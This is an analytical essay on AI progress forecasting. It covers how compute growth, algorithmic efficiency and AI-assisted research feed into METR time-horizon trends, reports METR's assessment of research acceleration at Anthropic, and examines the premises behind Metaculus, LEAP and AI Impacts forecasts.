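where E is the compute that researchers use for experiments and k is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help. A positive β means that each further proportional improvement is harder to find than the last. Dividing both sides by A gives

g_A = k × E^λ / A^β

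Suppose that E grows steadily. If algorithms improve too quickly, the bottom of the fraction outgrows the top and their progress slows. If they improve too slowly, it speeds up. Progress settles where top and bottom grow at the same rate, which requires β × g_A = λ × g_E, or

g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

At the recent pace of growth, half of this adjustment would take only months. The last step is to assume that training and experiments each keep a constant share of a company's research compute. They then both grow at the rate of the total, g, and the first growth equation becomes

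g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

If γ and λ/β are constant, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the horizon. Compute contributes to the horizon's growth in two ways, through larger training runs and through the experiments that improve algorithms.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for OpenAI's λ/β. With those values, ten times as much compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long if algorithms stay the same, and 7.7 times as long once the better algorithms arrive.

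They infer that γ is constant because the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. The inference is sound within the model, but these trends are weak evidence for the model itself. Research staff and revenue also grew quickly in those years, and data in which all the possible causes rise together can't be used to separate their effects.

The more recent data also fit the model less well. The horizon's growth rate was about 0.8 times that of training compute, which grows fivefold a year, on the seven-month trend, but is about 1.2 times that of compute on METR's trend since 2023. In a strictly proportional model, the two ratios would be the same. Either γ has risen, perhaps because of reasoning models, or something besides compute has been improving the algorithms. Davidson (2026) says in *Updates from METR report* that AI's own contribution to research has recently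 sped up progress without compute growing any faster.

### The test on Llama and Qwen models

Whitfill and colleagues tested the constancy of γ separately from the calendar. If it is constant, then

ln Y = constant + γ ln A + γ ln C

Models that differ in compute but share the same algorithms should therefore lie on a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales, and the lines for different families should have the same slope. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 each come in several sizes trained in nearly the same way. The researchers estimated horizons from benchmark scores for most of the comparisons. They also ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does.

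The 30 data points covered about four orders of magnitude of training compute. After allowing for a different starting level in each model family and benchmark, a single slope explained 90.6 percent of the remaining variation. But the lines flattened somewhat for the largest models.

One possible explanation is that Meta trained all its Llama models on the same text, so the largest, with 405 billion parameters, had no more data than the smallest, with 8 billion. The balance between size and data therefore varied across the Llama models, while it probably varied less across the models on METR's plot. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's compute with the least compute that would have produced the same error with the best balance of size and data, which raised the R² to 0.949.

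They consider the result consistent with their theory but not decisive. Two families are a small sample, and each model accounts for several of the 30 points. Both families also predate the widespread use of reasoning models, which may have a different slope.

The test also leaves out the theory's account of how algorithms improve, because it compares models with the same algorithms. With λ/β at 0.95, nearly half of the horizon's growth comes through algorithms. If algorithmic progress continued at its old rate regardless of compute, halving the growth of compute would cut the growth of the horizon by about 26 percent instead of 50 percent.

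The model implies algorithmic progress of 3.5-fold a year, close to the threefold rate that other researchers have found. But the 95 percent interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold, so almost any published estimate would have fallen within it.

### What OpenAI's compute plans imply

For their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep increasing at its past rate, and that after 2030 compute would keep growing at its rate for 2029 to 2030. On this path, OpenAI's compute stays near its historical trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

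| Milestone | If compute keeps its trend | On OpenAI's projected path |
|---|---|---|
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 2029 | 2033 |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | – | 7 years later than on trend |

The delay is longer at 80 percent reliability because AI reaches that milestone later, after more years of slower growth. Suppose horizons grow at full speed for two more years and then at half speed. A milestone three years away on the old trend would arrive after four years, but one six years away would arrive after ten.

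By the same calculation, a slowdown might not delay a near milestone. At the growth rate METR estimates for the period since 2023, AI would reach one-month tasks at 50 percent reliability in 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. So the four-year delay depends on starting from the slower trend that METR had measured by 2025. The slowdown could still delay longer tasks, or one-month tasks at higher reliability.

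Whitfill and colleagues also let γ fall as compute grows, since the flattening in their data could be real. This fitted the Llama and Qwen results slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. It also lengthened the forecast delays, from two years to seven for one-week tasks at 50 percent reliability, because each milestone needed more compute and so came later in the slow period. They conclude that their main forecast understates the delay if returns are falling.

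Another variant adds human researchers. Algorithmic progress now depends on experimental compute with a weight of 0.33 and on labour with a weight of 0.67. With λ/β at 0.95, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to

(1 + 0.95 × 0.33) × g + 0.95 × 0.67 × g_L

or about 1.31 times the growth rate of compute plus 0.64 times that of staff, g_L. OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.6-fold a year, a rate of 0.47 in natural logarithms. If compute grows fivefold, a rate of 1.61, the two terms are 2.11 and 0.30. Halving the growth of compute reduces their sum from 2.41 to 1.36, or by 44 percent. Whitfill and colleagues put the reduction at about 45 percent, so their main result barely changes.

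That result depends on labour growing slowly, but AI that does research also counts as labour. If effective research labour began to grow tenfold a year, the second term would rise from 0.30 to 1.47. Even with compute growing at half its old rate, the sum would be 2.53, slightly higher than before the slowdown. The main model excludes this possibility, known as software-only acceleration, by making experimental compute the only input to algorithmic progress. In such an acceleration, AI speeds up AI research enough for progress to quicken without faster growth in computing power. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is contestable and that their forecast would hold only until such an acceleration began.

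The two kinds of forecast are therefore more alike than their graphs make them look. Anyone who extends METR's line at a constant rate assumes that compute will keep growing or that something else will make up for a slowdown. In the Whitfill model, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of the time horizon by about a quarter to a half, depending on how much algorithmic progress relies on experiments.

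### Horizons on real work

Even if compute keeps growing, the forecasts could be wrong, because success on METR's tasks may be a poor guide to success in a real job. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it is, citing new data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does research tasks that the companies' own staff give it.

Naam compares the models' horizons inside OpenAI and Google with the horizons expected for the same models from Epoch AI's index, converted into METR's units. At 80 percent reliability, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. The best model available on September 1, 2026 should have had an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies estimates of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and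 9 minutes for Google.

The gap's effect on timelines depends on whether it is constant. A constant factor of 33 is five doublings, which would delay a milestone in real work by about 22 months at METR's rate since 2023, or by 2.7 years at the seven-month rate. Some forecasters have already allowed for a gap of this kind. Kokotajlo, writing with colleagues, expects the automated coder to need an 80 percent horizon of about a year on METR's scale, down from his earlier estimate of three. A working year is roughly 2,000 hours, which would correspond to about 60 hours of real work if the factor of 33 applied.

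A widening gap would be a bigger problem for extrapolation, because a fixed adjustment could not correct for it. Naam says the gap is widening, and that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implied. This evidence covers only four months at one company, and the mix of tasks that staff give to AI may change as they learn what it can do.

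Naam answers three objections from critics, one of which is that Epoch AI's index may be the wrong measure to compare with. The 26.7-hour figure does come from a conversion formula rather than a METR measurement, and it is beyond the 16 hours at which METR's earlier tasks stopped being reliable. Conversion error could explain some of the gap, but to explain most of it, the error would have to be far larger than the factor of 2.3 in ErnestScribbler's analysis.

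Another objection is that Anthropic may be well ahead of the other two companies. This has some outside support, since METR concluded in November 2026 that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam criticises Anthropic for the redactions, and outsiders can't calculate a comparable horizon for the company.

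The remaining objection is that some tasks may be impossible, which could have a large effect at 80 percent reliability. If 15 percent of requests inside a company would fail however capable the AI was, because of missing access or a mistaken idea, the AI would have to complete 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. METR removes broken tasks from its test, but a company's records may include them.

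The shape of the success curve could matter as much. In METR's formula, the 80 percent horizon is shorter than the 50 percent horizon by a factor of 2^(1.39/b), where b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The factor is 5 when b is 0.6 and 47 when b is 0.25. Real work probably has a lower b than METR's tidy tasks, because a short request can be confusing and a long one can be routine. An AI might then have a very short 80 percent horizon at work even if its 50 percent horizon were much closer to METR's. Naam's headline ratios are all at 80 percent, so they can't distinguish this from a general lack of ability.

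The human times aren't quite comparable either. METR times people who are new to the project, and says its figures probably overstate how long an expert who knew the project would take. A task that METR counts as two hours might take a company's own engineer half an hour. That would make AI's horizon look shorter inside the company, even if the AI performed equally well.

None of these replies shows that METR's trend carries over to real work. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, and its studies of other fields found similar exponential growth from different starting levels. That would make Naam's gap large but roughly constant. However, those studies also relied mostly on benchmarks.

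Growth could be slower on tasks where no program can check the answer. Reinforcement learning works best when success is clear and quick to confirm, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choices such as which research direction to pursue. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If developers have made the fastest gains on the tasks that are easiest to test, METR's slope would overstate growth on other tasks, and more compute alone might not close the gap.

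## Whether progress in algorithms depends on computing power

If computing power for AI stopped growing, AI could still improve through better algorithms. This is the main way a forecast could still come true if chip progress slowed, but only if researchers can keep finding better algorithms without ever-larger computers.

A simple case shows how much depends on that. A milestone is four orders of magnitude of effective compute away, and effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, so the wait should be four years. After two years, training compute stops growing. Algorithms must now supply the remaining two orders of magnitude alone. If they keep improving threefold a year, they add log₁₀ 3, or about 0.477, orders of magnitude annually, and the total wait is

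2 + 2/0.477 ≈ 6.2 years

If the stall also halves their pace, it is

2 + 2/0.239 ≈ 10.4 years

The pace might not settle at half, either. In the equation that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker use for algorithmic progress, each improvement makes the next one harder to find, and growth in experimental compute makes up for it. If experimental compute stays flat, progress keeps slowing. Improving the algorithms by a factor of M then takes

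t = (M^β − 1) / (βg)

where g is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency when the stall begins and β is how quickly improvements get harder to find. With g = ln 3, M = 100 and an illustrative β of 0.5, that is about 16.4 years. But AI could also take over some of the research and speed it up.

| Algorithms after compute stops growing | Total wait in years |
|---|---|
| Pace doubles, to ninefold a year | 4.1 |
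| Pace stays at threefold a year | 6.2 |
| Pace halves | 10.4 |
| Pace keeps falling (β = 0.5) | 18.4 |

Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress would almost cancel out the stall.

### Experiments need chips

Researchers seldom know in advance whether a change to a model will help. They train one version with the change and one without, compare the two, and repeat the test with larger models, because some gains shrink as models grow and others appear only in large models. These experiments all use chips, so a company with a fixed number of chips can't keep running more experiments each year, however many ideas its staff have.

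Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how well research labour can replace computing power in improving algorithms. If AI greatly increases the amount of research labour, the extra labour might make up for scarce experiments by choosing better ones. But if labour and computing power are strong complements, the extra labour will add little until more chips are available.

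The speedup from adding research labour alone depends on how well labour can substitute for experimental compute. Let L be research labour and E experimental compute, each measured as a multiple of its previous trend. If the pace of algorithmic progress is √(L × E), ten times the labour makes it 3.2 times as fast when E stays at 1. If the pace is 2/(1/L + 1/E), the same increase makes it only 1.8 times as fast, and no amount of labour can more than double it.

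AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. Cunningham and colleagues therefore count the compute for running models as another possible bottleneck, along with training data and the parts of research that AI still does badly.

### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

The benefit of an algorithm can also depend on compute after someone has found it. Many algorithms save little compute in a small training run but a great deal in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines how much of past progress came from such algorithms.

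Gundlach and colleagues measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain. If an old algorithm needs ten times as much compute as a new one to reach the same performance, the gain is 10. A 2024 study, also led by Ho, had estimated the total gain in language models from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000, or about 2.8-fold a year. They looked for the improvements that accounted for this total.

They began with a small Transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, and changed one component at a time. Most of the improvements they tested had a gain below 2. Together, the improvements had a gain of 7.9 over an LSTM, an older kind of network, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying their separate gains. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting up text, and models that run only part of their network at a time brought the total to about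 76. That left a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers in a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. To reach an undemanding level of error, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. For a more demanding level it needed 29 times as much. The reason is that the two follow scaling laws with different exponents. If error falls as C^(−b) for the old algorithm and C^(−b′) for the new one, the gain is proportional to

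C^(b′/b − 1)

where C is the compute used with the new algorithm. If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If b′ is larger, the gain grows with every increase in compute, without any further invention. When Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer with one that lacked four later improvements, the exponents were nearly equal, so those improvements did not depend on scale.

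Extending the lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023, gave these gains:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 |
| Improvements that do not depend on scale | 2.6 |
| All together | 3,360 |

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88 percent of the total gain from better algorithms, measured in logarithms. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20-fold. Over the same eleven years, that would be 1.3-fold a year for someone who never trained a larger model, compared with 2.1-fold a year for someone who kept up with the trend in compute.

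The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. In one calculation, a current type of Transformer gains 63 percent a year over the LSTM simply because training runs are growing, while its gain over a plain Transformer stays constant at a factor of 2. A forecaster who used the 63 percent figure as a rate of algorithmic progress would count growth in compute twice.

The 3,360 estimate is a long extrapolation. The fitted lines start at 10^16 FLOP, and the 2023 compute figure is more than a million times larger. The result is sensitive to the LSTM's exponent, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better tuning might narrow the gap, since few people have studied how to scale LSTMs. They did no experiments on data, and they left out reasoning models and all other developments after 2023.

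A figure in Cunningham and colleagues' paper also seems to conflict with the idea that progress is slow at small scales. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year at a fixed and now modest level of performance. This figure covers later years and measures time instead of operations, so it doesn't refute the earlier result, but it suggests that 1.3-fold a year is low as a general rule.

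### What scale dependence means for a stall

Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress. Their experiments support part of this. If training compute stopped growing, the gains from algorithms already in use would stop growing too, but a new algorithm would still provide whatever gain it offers at the existing scale. If someone had invented the Transformer while training runs were stuck at 10^22 FLOP, nearly all of the 352-fold gain would have been available at once.

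Researchers would still have to find such an algorithm, and growing compute may have helped them make such discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an improvement that matters at large scale can look unimpressive in a small test, so researchers without much compute can easily miss it.

Researchers may have found scale-dependent algorithms because compute was growing, since companies that expected larger training runs every year had good reason to look for algorithms suited to them. In that case, researchers would look for other kinds if compute stopped growing, and the historical record would overstate how much a stall would slow progress in algorithms. Nobody has tested this, because compute has never stopped growing for long enough. Cunningham and colleagues still list the historical dependence on compute among the evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration.

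Scale dependence is a particular problem for the idea of software-only acceleration. Forecasters often judge the prospects of such an acceleration from a ratio:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If r is above a threshold, usually 1, each round of improvement makes the next one come faster. If r is below the threshold, progress fades. If growing training runs have inflated the numerator of r, the estimate of r is too high.

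In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts this but thinks the correction is small, and uses invented numbers to explain why. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3 times. To remove the effect of scale, it should use the 2026 algorithms to train a model with only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the corrected gain is 2.5 times.

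The correction removes about a quarter of the growth in algorithmic efficiency, measured on a logarithmic scale. Davidson guesses that companies actually measure their progress every few months. In that case, training compute hardly grows between measurements, and the correction would be even smaller.

That argument is sound for a company's private figures if the guess about how companies measure is right. It is weaker for the threefold annual rate that many compute models use, because the studies behind that rate compare algorithms across a decade in which training runs grew enormously. It also doesn't address the need for experiments. Davidson asks companies to publish the corrected measurements, which would settle the question better than further argument.

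### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research at Anthropic. Anthropic had invited METR in, and the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

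METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

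The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests this may be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Alternatively, METR suggests, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so including the competitors could distort the comparison.

The result depends a good deal on the internal models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

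METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the present acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent, though it is very uncertain. Other causes probably contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began. METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI still can't make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although some researchers at Anthropic told METR they had seen early signs of such contributions.

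Readers can't check much of this because of Anthropic's redactions. According to METR, Anthropic made them because the information could help other developers go faster. METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which would be the most useful part for judging whether experiments are running short of chips.

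Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious. In a document published in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that document gave a central estimate just under 2 and said the true figure might be higher. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

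The assessment is good evidence that progress can speed up without faster growth in training compute. But Anthropic's compute was growing throughout, so METR did not observe what happens when that growth stops. The acceleration appears mainly on benchmarks with clear answers, and METR is unsure how far it extends to other work.

### How much faster the researchers must be

Even a doubling of progress would require a much larger increase in research labour, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out. Algorithms are only one source of growth in effective compute. If they supplied a share s of the old growth and training compute keeps to its old path, algorithms must improve

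1 + 1/s

times as fast to double the total. That is 3 times if they supplied half of it and 2.5 times if they supplied two-thirds. Cotra allows for uncertainty about AI's part in the speed-up and uses 2 to 3.

Labour is only one input to better algorithms. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter about equally and combine as in the square-root formula above. Because experimental compute stays on its old path, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, so progress 2 to 3 times as fast needs 4 to 9 times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so sustaining it takes still more labour. Cotra's final estimate for labour is about 10 times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report.

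The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because people are poor judges of their own speed and a different formula would have given a different answer. Under the less forgiving formula, more labour can at most double the pace of algorithmic progress, so it could not produce a 2.5-fold increase. If METR is right about the speed and its cause, experiments must be less of a bottleneck than that formula implies, unless experimental compute also started growing faster. METR's published finding rules out faster compute growth as an explanation only for training compute.

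A separate estimate uses Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) put this figure into several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

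Cotra did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. If the speed-up reinforces itself, Cotra's simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

### The AI Futures revision

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts. Lifland and colleagues take METR's figures to mean that AI progress is 1.7 times as fast as it used to be (80 percent of a 90 percent increase is 72 percent). That is about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large a speed-up by November 2026.

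Kokotajlo previously put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50 percent. All the forecasters in the group now consider 2027 likely, barring a deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

They reached the new dates for the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
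| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

The dates fall within about eighteen months of one another, but they come from overlapping evidence. Anthropic supplied the data on automation, and METR's estimate for Anthropic determines which simulations are kept. If Anthropic's figures are too high, or if the company is unusual, several of the dates will be too early.

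The February date deserves particular caution because the model gave less than 4 percent probability to what then happened. The model may be wrong, and keeping only the few simulations that matched events doesn't correct it. In those simulations, AI had usually matched a typical researcher's judgement by September 2026. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the date moved later. They are looking for what went wrong in the model and so far have only tentative explanations.

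### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Research can go faster with AI's help and still depend on growing inputs. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues when human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. It requires

ε₁ + ε₂ × ε₃ > 1

Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 percent change in another. ε₁ is the direct effect of better algorithms on the rate at which researchers find further improvements, ε₂ is the effect of more capable AI on that rate, and ε₃ is the effect of better algorithms on AI's capability. In the equation used for the stall, ε₁ is 1 − β, where β measures how much harder improvements become. AI's contribution, ε₂ × ε₃, must therefore exceed β. If β is 0.5, a contribution of 0.3 would slow the decline in the pace of progress but not prevent it.

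Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a self-sustaining acceleration requires each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them imply an average of about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. By that estimate, AI research was below the threshold in September 2026, but the figure was rising over the period, and they do not rule out crossing the threshold soon.

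Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical, arguing that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, because ideas get harder to find and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. Naam still expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, and allows that this forecast could prove too low, as many others have. The gap between 9 and 15 percent is a factor of only 1.7, compared with Naam's 5 to 10, so sceptics differ a lot about how far away the threshold is.

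Both estimates predate METR's report. Naam had also argued that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. The report does not refute that, because a single doubling of the pace is not runaway acceleration and could level off. It does make a weak feedback loop harder to believe, unless the 1.4 figure is closer to the truth or AI's share of the acceleration is much smaller than METR guesses.

### What remains of the input premise

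Forecasts depend less than they used to on the assumption that inputs such as computing power will keep growing, but they still need it. Suppose that compute and algorithms each supplied half of the old rate of progress, and that the total rate has since doubled while compute's contribution has stayed the same. Algorithms would now supply 1.5 times the old total rate, and compute 0.5 times. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at their new pace, AI would still progress 1.5 times as fast as it used to. But if algorithmic progress then slowed by half because researchers lacked the compute for experiments, AI would progress at only 0.75 times the old rate.

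If growth in computing power stalled, progress in algorithms would slow down gradually as improvements became harder to find. The stall may therefore have little effect on a milestone only a year or two away, and a forecast built on the old trend would place it too late. For a milestone in the late 2030s, years of flat compute could matter more than the present burst of speed, and the same forecast would place it too early. The estimate for Anthropic comes from a single company, and nobody has published a comparable assessment of its competitors.

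A sudden speed-up in progress makes forecasting methods wrong together, just as a stall does. If the pace doubles, a milestone that was three years away on the old trend is eighteen months away, whether the forecaster measured the distance in effective compute or in doublings of the time horizon. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues felt somewhat more confident in their forecasts because their modelling and evidence had improved. But under their improved model, the speed-up that METR reported less than three months later had been very unlikely.

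## What crowd forecasts and expert surveys assume

People who answer forecasting questions about AI usually give only a year or a probability. To find out whether a crowd's median depends on continued scaling, one has to infer the forecasters' premises from the wording of the question, any reasons they wrote down, their answers about hypothetical slowdowns, and how their forecasts change over time.

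### Current forecasts and their definitions

Metaculus has two long-running questions about general AI. The easier one is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. Its original wording requires a single software system to pass several tests that a typical college-educated person would find easy. One is a Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person through conversation.

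The harder question is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Its criteria include passing a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine, and showing some skill at robotics. The betting site Manifold has copied these criteria for its own market.

| Question | Date of forecast | Median | 25 to 75 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
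| Weakly general AI | December 2024 | December 2026 | September 2025 to October 2029 |
| | July 2025 | May 2027 | December 2025 to May 2030 |
| | Early 2026 | April 2028 | – |
| General AI | February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| | October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 |
| | March 2026 | September 2032 | – |

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives later dates. It regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the survey of April and May 2026, which defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

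The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. These dates are earlier than unconditional forecasts would be, because they leave out the chance that it doesn't happen before 2100. Someone with the median expert's views would give AGI a 40 percent chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and that chance would not reach 50 percent until the late 2050s.

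Surveys of AI researchers are the other main source of timeline forecasts. AI Impacts has run four, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. In the 2023 survey, the median date for machines outperforming workers at every task was 2047. More than 1,000 researchers took part in the latest survey, in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026.

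### Premises in the wording

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The 2047 median therefore excludes wars and other disasters that might stop research. It excludes a slump in AI investment or a shortage of chips only if respondents considered those major disruptions. The condition is thus weaker than assuming that scaling will continue, and respondents could interpret it in different ways.

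Small changes in wording also changed the answers a lot. Half the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of the milestone, and the median was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and the median was 34 years away. That difference is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. It suggests that many respondents had no worked-out model of AI progress, and only 7.6 percent said they had thought "a great deal" about when such machines would arrive. Respondents without such a model may not assume anything definite about computing power.

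The analysts then add their own assumptions. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that they have to fit a curve to each respondent's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. The choice of curve matters most for distant dates. The median for automating all occupations, 2116, was 93 years away in 2023, but respondents who gave probabilities for fixed dates usually considered nothing beyond 50 years. Their contribution to the median therefore depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

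LEAP's questions show how the available answers can build in an assumption. The panel had to say how well "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" progress would describe AI at the end of 2030, and no option fitted the view that AI would stall soon. A forum post called it a major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI. That description may be too strong, since the factory robots in the slow scenario still do only specific, repetitive tasks.

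The question was also about the percentage of panellists who would choose each scenario in 2030, not the probability of the scenario. A forecaster who expects 20 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" may be certain that progress will be moderate. The institute revised its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, after critics pointed out that it had confused the two.

### Reasons, conditions and revisions

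Forecasters' written reasons are a more direct source. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, analysed 1.7 million words of them to find out why forecasters expected fast or slow progress. Such reasons are good evidence of what forecasters disagree about but poorer evidence of what they all take for granted, because people seldom write down an assumption that nobody around them questions.

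Metaculus also lets users list key factors for a question. In October 2025, one factor listed for the weakly general question (Anthony, 2020) was the confirmation of multi-year contracts for computing power. This factor resembles the input premise, but it had no votes and was labelled as making the date *later*. It shows that somebody thought about computing power, but reveals little about the other 1,700 or so forecasters.

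A better test would be to ask each forecaster for two probabilities, one if growth in computing power continues and one if it stops. If a forecaster gives a 60 percent chance of AGI by 2040 in the first case and 15 percent in the second, the forecast depends heavily on that growth. If the second number were 50 percent, it would depend on growth much less. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions like these because they would show decision makers how forecasts change under different levels of investment.

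Without such questions, one can look at how forecasts change. The median Metaculus date for general AI moved more than three years later between February and October 2025. Training compute kept growing in those months, and METR's time horizons lengthened faster than their long-run average. Forecasters who simply extended either trend would have had no reason to move their dates so much later. They may have been reacting to particular models, such as GPT-5, which came out that August. The mix of forecasters may also have changed, since their number rose from about 1,500 to 1,800. Isolating the effect of news about scaling would require forecasts from the same people just before and just after the news.

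The forecast for the easier question, weakly general AI, moved more steadily. The Metaculus median was two years away in December 2024, 22 months away in July 2025, and still a little over two years away in early 2026. The date seems to be receding as time passes more than responding to evidence about growth. One possible reason is that the question requires somebody to carry out specific tests, and stronger models don't make that happen.

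LEAP offers a sharper clue, because the panel answered two questions about the same trend. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest 80 percent time horizon that METR had measured was 1.5 hours. Panellists forecast its length at the end of the year and the date when it would reach eight hours. Each pair of answers implies a rate of growth before the end of 2026 and another afterwards:

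| Group | Horizon at end of 2026 | Implied doubling time in 2026 | Year it reaches 8 hours | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7 months | 2030 | 29 to 39 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 7 months | 2028 | 10 to 20 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 8 months | 2037 | 7 to 8 years |

For 2026, experts and superforecasters predicted almost exactly METR's long-run trend, in which the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months. For later years, all three groups predicted much slower growth. If the experts had extended their own 2026 rate, they would have expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks in autumn 2027.

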